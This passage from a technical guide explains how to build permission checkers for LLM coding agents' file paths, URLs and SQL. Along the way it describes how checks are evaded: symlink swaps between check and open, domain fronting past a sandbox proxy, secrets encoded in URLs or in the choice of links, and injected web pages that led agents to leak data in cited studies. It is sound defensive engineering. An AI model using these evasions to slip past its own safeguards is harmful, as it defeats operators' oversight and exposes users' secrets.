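Some checkers skip step 4. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that normalises the path, compares its beginning with the permitted directory and rejects any `..` that remains. These checks stop a path whose text leads outside the directory, but they can't detect a link inside the directory that points outside it.

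Links also change the meaning of `..`. If `current` is a link from the workspace to `/home/ana/secrets`, Linux resolves `current/../notes.txt` by following the link first and then going up, which leads to `/home/ana/notes.txt`. A checker that cancels `current/..` as text gets `/home/ana/project/notes.txt`, which is in a different zone. Windows cancels the two components as text before looking anything up, according to Microsoft's *File path formats on Windows systems*. The checker has to use the same order as the interpreter.

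*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) presents a broker for macOS, a program that handles every file, program and network request from a confined coding agent and resolves each request before deciding on it. Of 15 scripted file-system attacks, 11 succeeded against an allowlist that only checked text. None succeeded against the broker, which blocked ten and held five for a person to review. The broker has other defences, but when Commey switched off path resolution alone, attacks that used links to disguise a file succeeded again.

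The broker still completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight requests for approval. But while building the tests, Commey found eight flaws in the broker. In seven of them, a name passed a check but later led to something else.

### What the checker must ask the operating system

| Feature | How it can mislead the checker | What the checker must ask |
|---|---|---|
| `..` | The parent depends on any link before it | Which directory is the real parent |
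| Symbolic link | The name redirects to another path | The target of every link along the way |
| Hard link | One file has two names, and neither redirects | How many names the file has, and its identity numbers |
| Mount | A directory shows the contents of another disk or directory | Which mounts apply to the tool's process |
| Letter case | `Notes` and `notes` may be one file or two | Whether each directory on the path distinguishes case |
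| Unicode | "é" can be one character or an "e" plus an accent | Whether both spellings lead to the same file |
| Windows path forms | One file has many valid spellings | The full path of the file once it is open |
| Network path | Looking it up contacts another computer | Nothing, until the shield permits the contact |

Linux follows at most 40 symbolic links in one path and then reports an error, according to the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*. The last component doesn't have to exist, because the call may create it. Commey's broker resolves the part that exists and appends the rest as written, but rejects any `..` in it.

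A hard link is harder to handle because both names refer directly to the same file, so resolving one doesn't reveal the other. Unix systems identify a file by a device number and an inode number, and also record how many names it has. If a file has more than one, the checker can detect that another name exists but not where it is. Commey's broker then requires a person's approval before reading the file. This also delays harmless reads, since git creates hard links when it copies a repository on the same disk.

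A path doesn't show whether it involves a mount either. A bind mount makes an existing directory appear in a second place, so a secrets directory can appear inside the workspace even though the path contains no link. A process can also have its own set of mounts, as programs in containers usually do, so a checker that runs outside the container may find a different file at the same path.

Whether letter case matters can vary within a single path. *Unsafe at Any Copy* (Basu, Sampson and colleagues, 2022) explains that Linux's ext4 file system has let administrators choose this for each directory since 2019. File systems also differ in which characters they match. Windows' NTFS and Apple's APFS treat the kelvin symbol as a letter K, while ZFS treats the two as different characters. On the Mac, APFS comes in case-sensitive and case-insensitive versions, and both keep the spelling that the file's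 creator used. The usual version also accepts either Unicode spelling of an accented letter, as *APFS Native Normalization* describes.

Lowercasing paths before comparing them is safe for refusing calls but not for permitting them, because on a case-sensitive disk `Project` and `project` can be two directories, only one of which is the workspace. For existing directories, the checker can compare device and inode numbers instead of names. A new file has no such numbers yet, so Commey's broker ignores case when it applies its restrictions to new names.

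Windows has the widest range of spellings for a path. Microsoft's documentation shows six paths to one file, three of them network addresses that lead back to the same machine. A path such as `C:notes.txt`, without a backslash after the colon, is relative to the current directory of drive C. Windows usually removes dots and spaces from the end of a path, but it skips this and all other normalisation for paths that begin with `\\?\`. The standard function for computing a full path does normalise these paths, so a checker that uses it can get a different path from the one Windows opens. Opening the file first and then getting the open file's path from Windows is safer.

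Unlike with other paths, the checker must recognise network paths from their text before it asks the operating system about them. Anthropic's documentation warns that looking up a network path can contact the computer it names and, on Windows, send the user's credentials. A link can also lead to a network path, so the checker should examine each link's target before following the link.

In the running example, `read_file` can contact an outside computer when given a network path, just as `fetch_url` can, and the path itself could carry a secret. Network paths therefore need a class that the shield blocks in the exposed state. Claude Code asks for separate approval before its file tools read from a network path, even if an allow rule covers the path, unless it is in a mode that skips permission checks.

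### Path rules in Claude Code

A path rule in Claude Code pairs `Read` or `Edit` with a pattern, and it can deny a matching call, ask a person to approve it or allow it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. In the zone table, by contrast, the most specific directory takes precedence, so an operator could mark one folder inside the secrets directory as public.

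The start of a pattern determines which directory it is relative to. Two slashes mean the root of the disk, and `~/` means the home directory. A single slash means a directory that depends on which settings file contains the rule, so `/Users/alice/file` is not an absolute path here. Other patterns are relative to the current directory.

How deep a pattern reaches can depend on the type of rule. Suppose a project has one directory called `src` at the top and another inside `vendor`:

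| Pattern in the project's settings | As an allow rule | As a deny rule |
|---|---|---|
| `src/**` | top `src` only | both |
| `/src/**` | top `src` only | top `src` only |
| `**/src/**` | both | both |

Only the first pattern matches differently in allow and deny rules. A deny rule for one directory also covers other directories with the same name, but an allow rule doesn't, so the difference errs toward caution. A plain file name such as `.env` matches at any depth in both types of rule.

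The same symbols can have different meanings in other agents. In Claude Code, a single `*` matches only within one path component, but in OpenCode, another coding agent, it also matches slashes. `docs/*.md` therefore covers files in subdirectories of `docs` in OpenCode but not in Claude Code. An operator who copies an allow rule from Claude Code to OpenCode may permit more than intended.

When a path goes through a symbolic link, Claude Code checks both the requested path and the file it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. The same asymmetry applies to calls with several possible readings. If Claude Code can't work out where a path leads, its file tools reject the call.

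Suppose the operator allows `Read(~/project/**)` and denies `Read(~/secrets/**)`. The agent asks twice for `current/settings.toml`, and between the two calls someone changes where the link `current` points:

| Step | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Requested path | `/home/ana/project/current/settings.toml` | the same |
| Target of `current` | `/home/ana/project/releases/v2` | `/home/ana/secrets` |
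| Resolved path | `/home/ana/project/releases/v2/settings.toml` | `/home/ana/secrets/settings.toml` |
| Zone | workspace | secret |
| Allow rule | applies, since both paths match | does not apply, since only the requested path matches |
| Deny rule | does not apply | applies, since the resolved path matches |
| Result | allow | deny |

The running example's shield would also allow the second read but would move to the exposed state. Both approaches depend on the checker finding the resolved path.

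These rules cover Claude Code's own file tools and the file commands it recognises in a shell, including redirection targets. They don't cover scripts that open files themselves. For those, Anthropic recommends a sandbox that the operating system enforces. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares coding agents with operating systems, found that Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents all attach path limits to individual tools instead of to the whole process.

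*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes an agent working on a fluid-flow simulation program. The compiler has to read certain confidential files to build the program, but the agent must not read them. Path rules can't express this because they specify a file, but not which program may read it or where its contents may go afterwards. Roy listed 15 ways the contents could reach the agent. The permission rules and the sandbox both covered two of them, the sandbox alone covered seven, the rules alone covered one, and neither covered the other five. Roy tried only two of the 15 in practice, and most of the entries are based on documentation and reasoning.

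### The gap between checking and opening

A correctly resolved path can become wrong before the tool uses it. If the checker resolves a path and the tool then opens it by name, another process can replace a directory with a link between the two steps. This gap is called "time of check to time of use", or TOCTTOU. *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, by Wei and Pu, lists 224 pairs of file-system calls that may leave it open.

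Repeating the check does not reliably help. In *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) defeated a defence that did so several times, and then a stronger version that added random variation. They concluded that privileged Unix programs should never use the separate checking call.

A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (July 2026), found only two papers devoted to this problem in AI agents. One of them, *Mind the Gap* (2025), studies longer gaps, in which an agent checks something with one tool call and acts on it with a later one. Its remedy is to merge the two calls into a single tool. The short gap between check and action inside one call matters too, because an agent that can run programs can leave one running to change the directory. Commey tested this in a version of the broker without its two defences, and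 the swap succeeded in all ten trials. With either defence in place, it never succeeded.

On Linux, a program can close most of the gap by opening files relative to a directory handle. A handle refers to a directory that is already open and keeps referring to it even if someone renames it. The call `openat2`, available since Linux 5.6, takes a handle, a path and a set of flags that restrict how the kernel follows the path. The check then happens during the same walk that opens the file. The Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* define six flags:

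| Flag | Effect |
|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Fails if the path leaves the directory at any point |
| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | Treats the directory as the root of the disk, so `..` and absolute links stay inside it |
| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | Fails if any component is a symbolic link |
| `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` | Fails on special links in `/proc` that can lead out of a container |
| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | Fails if the path crosses a mount, including a bind mount |
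| `RESOLVE_CACHED` | Fails if the lookup would have to wait for the disk; this flag is for speed |

A tool could handle the first call in the worked example as follows:

1. When the session starts, open `/home/ana/project` and keep the handle.
2. Resolve the request to `releases/v2/settings.toml` inside the workspace, classify it, and note the file's device and inode numbers.
3. Open that resolved path relative to the handle, with `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` and `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV`.
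4. Check that the open file has the same numbers and only one name, then read from it.

If someone changes `current` after step 2, the change has no effect because the path no longer contains `current`. If someone replaces `releases` with a link, the call fails. If someone moves a secret file into the same place, the numbers no longer match.

`RESOLVE_BENEATH` alone would not be enough for the system zone, because `/usr/local/etc` lies beneath `/usr`. The tool must also use the resolved path and ban symbolic links, so that the kernel follows the same path the tool classified. No flag detects hard links, so step 4 counts the file's names. The ban on crossing mounts breaks projects that use mounts legitimately.

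FreeBSD 13 has an equivalent of `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. On macOS, Commey's broker gets a similar result by opening the path one component at a time and refusing links at each step. Basu and colleagues caution that such calls reduce confusion over names but don't eliminate it, because programmers still have to choose the right options. Even when the file is already open, another process can write a secret into it before the tool reads it.

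### What a directory class hides

A directory class gives a file's location but not its contents. If someone has pasted a password into a workspace file, the shield stays in the clean state after the agent reads it. Commey's broker reduces this risk by asking for approval before it reads files with names typical of credentials, wherever they are in the workspace. It skips this step for a file the agent wrote itself if a hash shows that the contents haven't changed. Because the check relies on file names, it would still miss a password in `notes.txt`.

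If the operator adds a tool called `write_file`, the class also doesn't show whether another program will later run the file or apply its settings. Editors, shells, package managers and git all read instructions from files in or near a project, usually outside the agent's sandbox. Commey tested eight attacks that planted such a file. All eight succeeded against both the text-only allowlist and a version that also sandboxed commands, because both allowed writes to the workspace. The broker blocked three and held the other five for a person to review.

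Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists ten protected directories and a longer set of protected files. Ordinary allow rules don't pre-approve writes to them. The running example could likewise put such files in a separate class. But a list of names will miss some directories, because certain tools recognise a directory by the files inside it rather than by its name.

A call that adds a line to a file can also have the same path as one that erases everything in it. Claude Code applies the same `Edit` rules to shell redirections that append and to those that overwrite. A shield that should permit additions to a log but protect its existing entries needs separate classes for appending and overwriting, and must use the tool's options to tell them apart. For new files, the tool can have the kernel create the file only if none exists, which prevents accidental overwriting without a separate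 check. Appending isn't always safer, because a line added to a shell's start-up file can run a program the next time someone opens a terminal.

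## URLs sorted by domain

The checker can use the operating system to find which file a path leads to. A URL often leads to someone else's computer, and just contacting that computer may break the rule. The checker therefore has to classify the URL from its text before any request is sent.

In the running example, `fetch_url` has two classes, internal and external, and the shield blocks external fetches in the exposed state. Suppose the company owns the domain `example.com` and controls every host under it. Then a URL is internal if its host is `example.com` or ends in `.example.com`.

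### From text to domain class

Kallus and Smith (2023), in *dippy_gram*, a comparison of URL parsers, divide a URL into seven parts. In `https://ana@wiki.example.com:8443/plans?view=full#costs` they are:

| Part | Text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | The protocol to use |
| User information | `ana` | The account to use |
| Host | `wiki.example.com` | The machine to contact |
| Port | `8443` | The service on that machine; each scheme has a default |
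| Path | `/plans` | The page or file |
| Query | `view=full` | Extra information for the server |
| Fragment | `costs` | A place within the page, which the fetcher does not send to the server |

The checker goes from text to class in seven steps:

1. Parse the text into its parts. Reject text that has no scheme or that the parser can read only by repairing it.
2. Check the scheme. Only `http` and `https` continue. A `file` URL opens a file on the agent's own machine, so it belongs with the paths.
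3. Reject any user information.
4. Put the host into canonical form: lower-case it, convert international characters to ASCII and remove a trailing dot.
5. If the host is a numeric address, classify it by address range instead of by domain.
6. Compare the host with the company's domains, one label at a time from the right. A label is the text between two dots.
7. Rebuild the URL from the parsed parts and pass that version to the program that fetches it.

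A URL that fails along the way goes to unclassified.

Step 1 requires a scheme because text without one can be ambiguous. As Kallus and Smith point out, `localhost:911` looks like port 911 on the host `localhost`, but it has the same form as `tel:911`, where `tel` is the scheme. Step 3 refuses URLs with user information because an attacker can make that part look like a trusted host. Few fetches need user information, so this rarely blocks a legitimate fetch.

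Host names are case-insensitive, but paths may be case-sensitive, so the checker must lower-case only the scheme and the host. A trailing dot marks a complete name. Without one, some computers try adding a local domain to a short name, so `wiki` may mean `wiki.example.com` on the company's network and something else elsewhere. The checker should mark single-label names like `wiki` as unclassified unless the operator has listed them.

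Internationalised names have an ASCII spelling for network lookups, so `bücher.example` becomes `xn--bcher-kva.example`. The conversion rules have changed. Older software turns the German ß into "ss", while newer software keeps it as a separate letter, so the checker and the fetcher could get different domains from the same URL.

Some Cyrillic letters look exactly like Latin ones. Their ASCII spellings differ, so the checker can tell them apart, but a person asked to approve the fetch may not be able to. *yoU aRe a Liar* (Ajmani, Koishybayev and Kapravelos) cites a study in which users correctly identified the host in only 40% of obfuscated URLs. An approval prompt should therefore show the converted host separately from the rest of the URL.

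Numeric addresses also have several written forms. The address 192.0.2.1 is a 32-bit number, and some programs accept it as 3221225985. A numeric address has no domain, so the checker can classify it as internal only if the operator has listed the company's address ranges.

Comparing whole labels in step 6, like comparing whole path components, prevents false matches on partial names. The host `notexample.com` ends with the text `example.com`, but its second label from the right is `notexample`, so it does not match that domain.

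### Registrable domains and the Public Suffix List

The operator in the running example has listed the company's domains, but a checker sometimes has to group hosts that nobody has listed, for example to save a person's approval for a whole site. Checkers usually group them by registrable domain, the part of a name that one customer registers.

Taking the last two labels works for `docs.example.com` but not for `shop.example.co.uk`, because thousands of unrelated companies have names under `co.uk`. The Public Suffix List, which Mozilla started and volunteers maintain, records the suffixes under which separate parties can get names. The checker finds the longest suffix on the list that matches the host, then adds one more label. (A few entries contain wildcards or exceptions.)

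| Host | Public suffix | Registrable domain |
|---|---|---|
| `docs.example.com` | `com` | `example.com` |
| `shop.example.co.uk` | `co.uk` | `example.co.uk` |
| `alice.github.io` | `github.io` | `alice.github.io` |
| `github.io` | `github.io` | none |

`github.io` is on the list because GitHub gives each user a separate site under it. Such entries form the list's private section, which some software libraries leave out by default. A checker that uses such a library would put Alice's site in the same class as every other user's. An old copy of the list causes the same problem for newer hosting services.

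The Public Suffix List doesn't show which domains belong to the same company, so the operator still has to name the internal ones. It can help catch mistakes in the operator's list, since a rule that allows everything under a public suffix is almost certainly too broad.

### Two specifications for one syntax

Programmers who write a URL parser can follow either of two specifications. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, released RFC 3986 in 2005 and still regards it as current. WHATWG, which maintains web standards, first published its URL Standard in 2012, still updates it, and intends it to replace RFC 3986.

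According to Kallus and Smith, the main difference between the two standards is that WHATWG defines what a parser should do with a malformed URL, whereas RFC 3986 leaves this to the programmer. Most browsers follow WHATWG. Many libraries and command-line tools follow the RFC, and some mix the two.

The specifications agree on the host of an ordinary URL. They can lead to different hosts in a few situations:

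- **Separators:** WHATWG treats a backslash in a web address as a path separator and the RFC does not. A path separator ends the host, so two parsers can disagree about where the host stops.
- **Ignored characters:** a WHATWG parser drops tabs, while a strict RFC parser rejects the URL. A lenient one may keep the tab or encode it, and then gets a different host.
- **Numeric hosts:** WHATWG converts unusual spellings of an address into the standard one. Under the RFC's grammar, the same text can count as an ordinary name.

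A checker can avoid most of this by accepting only URLs that are plainly valid under both specifications and marking those with backslashes, control characters or odd numeric hosts as unclassified. Writing a new parser is riskier than it sounds. *Parsing Millions of URLs per Second* (2023) describes a library that implements little beyond the WHATWG standard, yet has about 20,000 lines of code.

It also helps to use one parser for both checking and fetching. *Don’t mix URL parsers* (2022), a post by the lead developer of the download tool curl, recommends this. Since 2018, curl's library has let other programs call its URL parser directly, so they can read a URL exactly as curl will. (Parser disagreement in general has its own section.)

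Two programs that agree on a URL's host may still send different bytes for the path and query. According to *Guidelines for URL Storage and Comparison* (2026), the bytes that one Windows networking library sends depend on its option settings, and many other HTTP libraries probably mishandle URLs that break the escaping rules.

### Studies that compare URL parsers

Reynolds, Bates and Bailey (2022), in *Equivocal URLs*, compared widely used URL parsers and found that every one departed from the standards. They sorted thousands of differences into seven pitfalls. In the worst cases, one URL made two programs contact different hosts. They also showed that such URLs could evade Google Safe Browsing and VirusTotal, two services that detect malicious addresses. The study covered fifteen parsers, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), which applies the same kind of comparison to a Python data format.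 Reynolds (2022) later described nine differences in a thesis.

Ajmani and colleagues took 1,445 URLs from the test suites of popular parsers and gave each suite's URLs to the other parsers. They counted 4,262 inconsistencies across eight parsers in five programming languages. Of these, 56% concerned the scheme, host or port, which browsers use together to decide whether two pages belong to the same site.

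These counts don't measure how often parsers disagree on ordinary URLs, because test suites collect awkward ones. They also depend heavily on the suite. About a third of the URLs came from the tests for whatwg-url, a JavaScript implementation of the WHATWG standard, and other parsers differed from the expected result on 290 to 440 of those 497. Even rare disagreements matter for a checker, though, because an attacker can choose an awkward URL.

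Kallus and Smith automatically searched for new disagreements between URL parsers. Their program started with 200 URLs from a browser engine's tests and altered them at random or by swapping grammatical parts. It ran each URL through six Python parsers and recorded which code each parser executed. It then made further changes to the URLs that triggered a new combination of code. The program reported a URL if some parsers accepted it and others didn't, or if all accepted it but divided it differently.

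The search found numerous bugs, and maintainers had fixed four by the time of the paper. All six parsers also accepted a host containing a character that both specifications forbid, so agreement between parsers doesn't prove that a URL is valid. The individual results from 2022 and 2023 are for old software versions, so an operator would have to repeat the tests on the versions in use.

### Domain rules in WebFetch

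Claude Code reads web pages with a tool called WebFetch, whose permission rules match the host of the requested URL. Anthropic documents several patterns that can follow the prefix `domain:`. `example.com` matches only that host, while `*.example.com` matches its subdomains at any depth but not `example.com` itself. A lone `*` matches every host. A wildcard anywhere else matches text only up to the next dot.

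Six URLs show how the forms differ:

| URL | `example.com` | `*.example.com` | `example.*` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `https://example.com/docs` | match | no | match |
| `https://EXAMPLE.com./docs` | match | no | match |
| `https://a.b.example.com/` | no | match | no |
| `https://example.org/` | no | no | match |
| `https://notexample.com/` | no | no | no |
| `https://example.attacker.test/` | no | no | no |

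The second URL matches like the first because Claude Code ignores letter case and removes a trailing dot. The last row shows why a trailing wildcard must not cross a dot. A domain's owner can create any subdomain under it, including one called `example`. If `*` could stand for `attacker.test`, the third rule would match `example.attacker.test`, and anyone who owned a domain could get past the rule.

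`example.*` is still a poor allow rule. There are more than a thousand top-level domains such as `org`, and an attacker may be able to register `example` under one where the company hasn't. The operator needs the first two rules together to cover the internal class in the running example.

In Anthropic's API for Claude, by contrast, an entry for `example.com` also covers its subdomains, and wildcards in the domain are invalid, according to Anthropic's *Server tools*. An operator who copies `example.com` from a Claude Code allow rule therefore permits more hosts than that rule did.

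### From host name to machine

Before connecting, the fetcher looks up the host's numeric address in the domain name system (DNS), and the domain's owner sets that address. An external name can therefore lead to an address inside the company's network, where servers may accept any request from another internal machine. An internal name can also lead to a server the company doesn't control. If the company leaves a subdomain pointing to a cloud service it no longer rents, another customer may be able to take over that service.

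A safer fetcher looks up the name once, checks every address in the answer, and connects to one of them. If it looked up the name again before connecting, the domain's owner could have changed the answer since the check, just as a file can change between being checked and being opened. Anthropic says that Claude Code refuses WebSocket connections, which deliver live messages, to hosts that the user's machine resolves to a private address. If a proxy does the lookup instead, Claude Code doesn't check the resulting address.

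A DNS lookup can leak data even if no connection follows, because the domain's own DNS servers receive the host name, which may have a secret written into a subdomain. The shield should therefore check the URL's text first, and permit the lookup only if it would permit the fetch.

Redirects change the destination after the first request. Suppose the agent is in the exposed state and follows a short link on the company's own server:

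| Hop | URL | Class | Shield's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `https://go.example.com/handbook` | internal | permit |
| 2 | `https://docs.vendor.test/handbook` | external | block |

If a fetcher follows redirects automatically, the shield doesn't check the second request. The fetcher should stop at each redirect and submit the new URL as a new call. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), a blog post based on watching the program run, reports that WebFetch automatically follows redirects that stay on the same host. This is reasonable for domain classes, since the host hasn't changed. A tool that runs a full browser needs more checks, because a page can trigger more requests for images and scripts.

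The fetch tool in Docker's agent software addresses a related risk. When a redirect leads to another host, the tool drops any headers the operator configured, so a password meant for one server doesn't reach the next. This doesn't protect data in the URL itself, and Docker recommends a list of allowed domains as the stronger protection.

The alternative is to enforce the domain list at the network layer, by forcing all connections from the agent's sandbox through a proxy. The proxy handles a redirect to another host as a new connection, and it also covers URLs inside shell commands, which a checker often can't find. In the running example, the proxy would need a signal when the agent enters the exposed state, because the permitted hosts change then.

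A proxy usually can't read encrypted traffic. According to Anthropic's *secure deployment* guide, its sandbox proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the host name the program supplies. A program can get around this check with domain fronting, in which it gives an allowed host name on the outside of the encrypted connection and requests a different host inside it. Preventing this requires a proxy that decrypts the traffic and inspects the request.

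*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against web pages that tell an agent to send data to an attacker. An agent using a small open-weights model sent data out in about 89% of 480 runs, and a check of its final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. Allowing only listed domains and analysing chains of redirects worked considerably better than changing the prompt. The leak rate may not carry over to stronger models, especially as the test put the secret directly in the model's context. The advantage of these network controls should carry over more easily, because they don't depend on the model recognising an attack.

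### What a domain class hides

The domain class doesn't include the HTTP method. GET retrieves a page, while POST can upload data and DELETE can remove it. If the operator lets `fetch_url` take a method as an argument, the checker should use a separate class for each combination of domain and method. This takes no extra parsing, because the methods form a short fixed list. Even a GET request can have side effects, such as cancelling a subscription.

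The difference matters in Claude Code because a rule that allows WebFetch on a domain also lets sandboxed shell commands connect to that domain, and a shell command can use any HTTP method. An operator who wants to allow only page reading can write a WebFetch rule without a domain, which leaves the sandbox's list of allowed domains unchanged but allows fetches from every site.

A host can also serve many unrelated customers. Docker and Anthropic both warn that allowing `github.com` could let an agent send data out, since anyone can publish there. PromptArmor's *what domains should i add to my allowlist* describes the same problem in cloud storage, where a wildcard for the provider's parent domain, written to reach one storage area, also matches any storage area that an attacker rents.

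If a storage area has its own subdomain, the operator can allow that exact host. On `github.com`, customers share one host and their URLs differ only in the path, so the class would have to include the start of the path. Not every tool supports this. Anthropic's interface accepts paths in the domain filter for web search, but an entry with a path never matches a web fetch.

A URL can carry data to the server in its path, query or subdomain. An agent can encode a secret or split it up, so checking for known secrets is not enough. When Lan and colleagues spread the data over several requests, the amount detectable in any single request fell by 73%.

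To limit risk, Anthropic forbids Claude to construct URLs for its web fetch tool. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude may fetch only URLs that have already appeared in the conversation, such as in a user's message or an earlier search result, and they can't exceed 250 characters. Anthropic says some risk remains.

An agent can leak information even by choosing between fixed URLs. If a malicious page offers 16 links to the attacker's server, each choice of link conveys 4 bits, because 2^4 is 16. Leaking a 128-bit key would take 32 such fetches. Limiting the agent to five fetches would cap the leak at 20 bits, although more links per page would raise that cap.

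Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, include a check called `url_carries_data` in their system, FORGE. FORGE records which messages and tool results may have influenced each call. It refuses to fetch a web page if all of these conditions hold:

- The call may depend on untrusted content.
- The URL does not come from the user's request or another trusted source.
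- The user did not ask the agent to browse, or `url_carries_data` finds that the URL contains data from the agent's context.

The check examines every part of the URL that the fetcher exposes to the destination, so it will presumably refuse some harmless requests, such as a search for a phrase from a document. A URL that the user supplied passes regardless of its contents. Unlike the rule in the running example, this one depends only on whether untrusted content may have influenced the agent, not on whether the agent has read a secret.

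Palumbo and colleagues tested the policy on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using five rounds of 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks. With and without the policy, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. The policy reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the completion rate for harmless tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. The policy includes other rules, such as those about payees and deletions, so these figures don't show how much the URL check contributed.

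A stricter policy, which refused consequential calls once any untrusted content had entered the context, let 0.6% of attacks succeed, but the agent completed only 33.2% of harmless tasks. Checking individual arguments therefore let the agent complete many more harmless tasks with almost the same security. Under FORGE's own policy, many of the attacks that the benchmark counted as successful were attempts that FORGE had blocked. Excluding those, ten of 4,745 attacks succeeded. In all ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which involved no tool call for FORGE to check.

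## SQL sorted by statement type

A single piece of SQL, the language most databases use, can contain several statements, statements nested inside others, and calls to code stored on the server. The checker has to find all of them before it can assign a class.

In the running example, every `run_sql` call is still unclassified. Suppose the tool connects to PostgreSQL, an open-source database server. The operator wants to let the agent read and add rows freely, require a person's approval before it changes or deletes rows, and forbid it from altering the database's structure or settings.

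| Class | Typical commands | Shield's answer |
|---|---|---|
| read | `SELECT` | permit |
| insert | `INSERT` | permit |
| update | `UPDATE` | escalate |
| delete | `DELETE` | escalate |
| schema change | `CREATE`, `ALTER`, `DROP`, `TRUNCATE` | block |
| administration | `GRANT`, `SET`, `VACUUM` | block |

`TRUNCATE` empties a whole table. It sits with the schema changes because it can't spare particular rows.

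### From text to statement class

The checker assigns a class in five steps:

1. Tokenise the text, which means dividing it into keywords, names, numbers, quoted strings and symbols. Comments usually drop out here.
2. Parse the tokens into a syntax tree, which records which parts belong inside which.
3. Separate the statements, if there are several.
4. Walk each tree to the bottom and note the class of every command and function call.
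5. Take the most dangerous class found, which here is the lowest one in the table.

If the parser rejects the text, or the tree contains something the checker has no rule for, the call goes to unclassified.

A checker has to tokenise SQL before splitting it into statements. The query `SELECT id FROM notes WHERE body = 'delete this; thanks'` contains a semicolon and the word "delete", but both are inside a string, so this is a single read statement. A checker that split the text at semicolons would get two broken pieces, and one that searched for forbidden words would refuse the query. PostgreSQL's parser splits statements itself. The npm package *@pgql/parse*, which makes this parser available to JavaScript programs, returns a list of trees because one string can hold several statements.

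Step 5 is sound here because the shield's responses only get stricter further down the table. If the operator instead permitted deletes but not inserts, a call that did both would be classed as a delete and permitted. In that case, the checker should keep every class it finds, and the shield should permit the call only if it permits all of them.

### Why the first keyword is not enough

A simpler checker could look at the first word and treat `SELECT`, `WITH` and `EXPLAIN` as reads. It would permit all five of these statements:

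| Statement | By first keyword | By full tree |
|---|---|---|
| `WITH gone AS (DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'void' RETURNING id) SELECT count(*) FROM gone` | read | delete |
| `SELECT * INTO orders_copy FROM orders` | read | schema change |
| `EXPLAIN ANALYZE UPDATE orders SET status = 'paid' WHERE id = 7` | read | update |
| `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = 7 FOR UPDATE` | read | update |
| `SELECT archive_order(7)` | read | unclassified |

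A `WITH` clause defines a temporary result that the rest of the query can use. According to PostgreSQL's *WITH Queries (Common Table Expressions)*, each part of the clause can be an `INSERT`, `UPDATE` or `DELETE` as well as a `SELECT`. Lane (2026) confirmed on a developers' mailing list, in *PostgreSQL select-only CTE removal is too aggressive?*, that a part that changes data always runs to completion, even if the main query doesn't use its result, while PostgreSQL skips a `SELECT` part that nothing refers to. The checker must therefore count a `DELETE` wherever it occurs in the tree. The row count that PostgreSQL reports may not reveal the deletion, because it covers only the main statement.

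PostgreSQL's `SELECT INTO` looks like an ordinary query but creates a new table from the results. `EXPLAIN` by itself only displays the server's plan for a statement. With `ANALYZE`, PostgreSQL runs the statement to measure it, side effects included, so using `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` on an `UPDATE` performs the update.

A `SELECT` with `FOR UPDATE` returns rows and locks them. In PostgreSQL, other users can still read the locked rows but must wait to change them. The server requires the privilege to update a table before it grants the lock, so the statement fits the update class.

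The function call is harder to classify because the parse tree contains the function's name but not its code. PostgreSQL's own classification doesn't help. In *BUG #19069*, a user expected a function that takes a lock to run like a data change when placed inside a `WITH` clause. Lane replied that calling a volatile function, meaning one that may have side effects, does not make PostgreSQL reclassify a `SELECT` as data-modifying. The checker therefore needs a list of functions that the operator has reviewed. It also has to know which function a name refers to, since two schemas (named groups of tables and functions) can each contain an `archive_order`. A query with no function call in its text can still run one if it reads from a view, which is a stored query that behaves like a table.

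The first keyword can also be misleading in statements other than reads. For example, `INSERT ... ON CONFLICT DO UPDATE` changes an existing row if the new one conflicts with it.

*AgentNLQ* (2026), a system that answers questions by writing SQL, instead uses a list of nine forbidden statement types, from `insert` to `replace`. Such a list needs to be reviewed with every new server version. PostgreSQL 19, for example, added `REPACK`, a command that rebuilds tables. A checker that permits only the tree nodes on its list would put `REPACK` in unclassified without any update.

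### Why the checker must know the server

SQL has an international standard, but every database system has its own dialect. *Dialect-Agnostic SQL Parsing via LLM-Based Segmentation* (An, Mahathevan and Rigger, 2026) gives the example `3 * 2 || '7'`. PostgreSQL multiplies first, then joins 6 and 7 to get 67. SQLite joins 2 and 7 first, then multiplies 3 by 27 to get 81. MySQL treats `||` as "or" and returns true. A `DELETE` with this expression in its `WHERE` clause would have the same statement type on all three systems but could delete different rows.

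Two database systems can also parse a statement into the same tree but execute it differently. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) opened a transaction, dropped a table and then rolled back on four systems. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table. MySQL and MariaDB did not, because they commit automatically before a schema change.

How a server parses SQL also depends on its settings. In PostgreSQL, `standard_conforming_strings` determines whether a backslash in an ordinary string literal escapes the next character. Neon's *PostgreSQL 19 Beta 1 is here* gives the example `'it\'s broken'`. With the setting off, the backslash makes the middle quotation mark part of the string, but with it on, the string ends after `it\` and the server reads the remaining text as SQL. A checker that assumes the wrong setting will therefore misplace the boundary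 between data and commands.

PostgreSQL (2026) forced the setting on in version 19, released on 19 November. PostgreSQL developers described the old option as a potential security hazard for applications that assume the wrong server setting. The default had been "on" for fifteen years, but older servers still allow "off" and let a session switch it, so the checker has to query the value in the session that will run the statement. Text encoding can matter too. A fix described in PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2025) makes the client's quoting functions check that their input is valid in its encoding.

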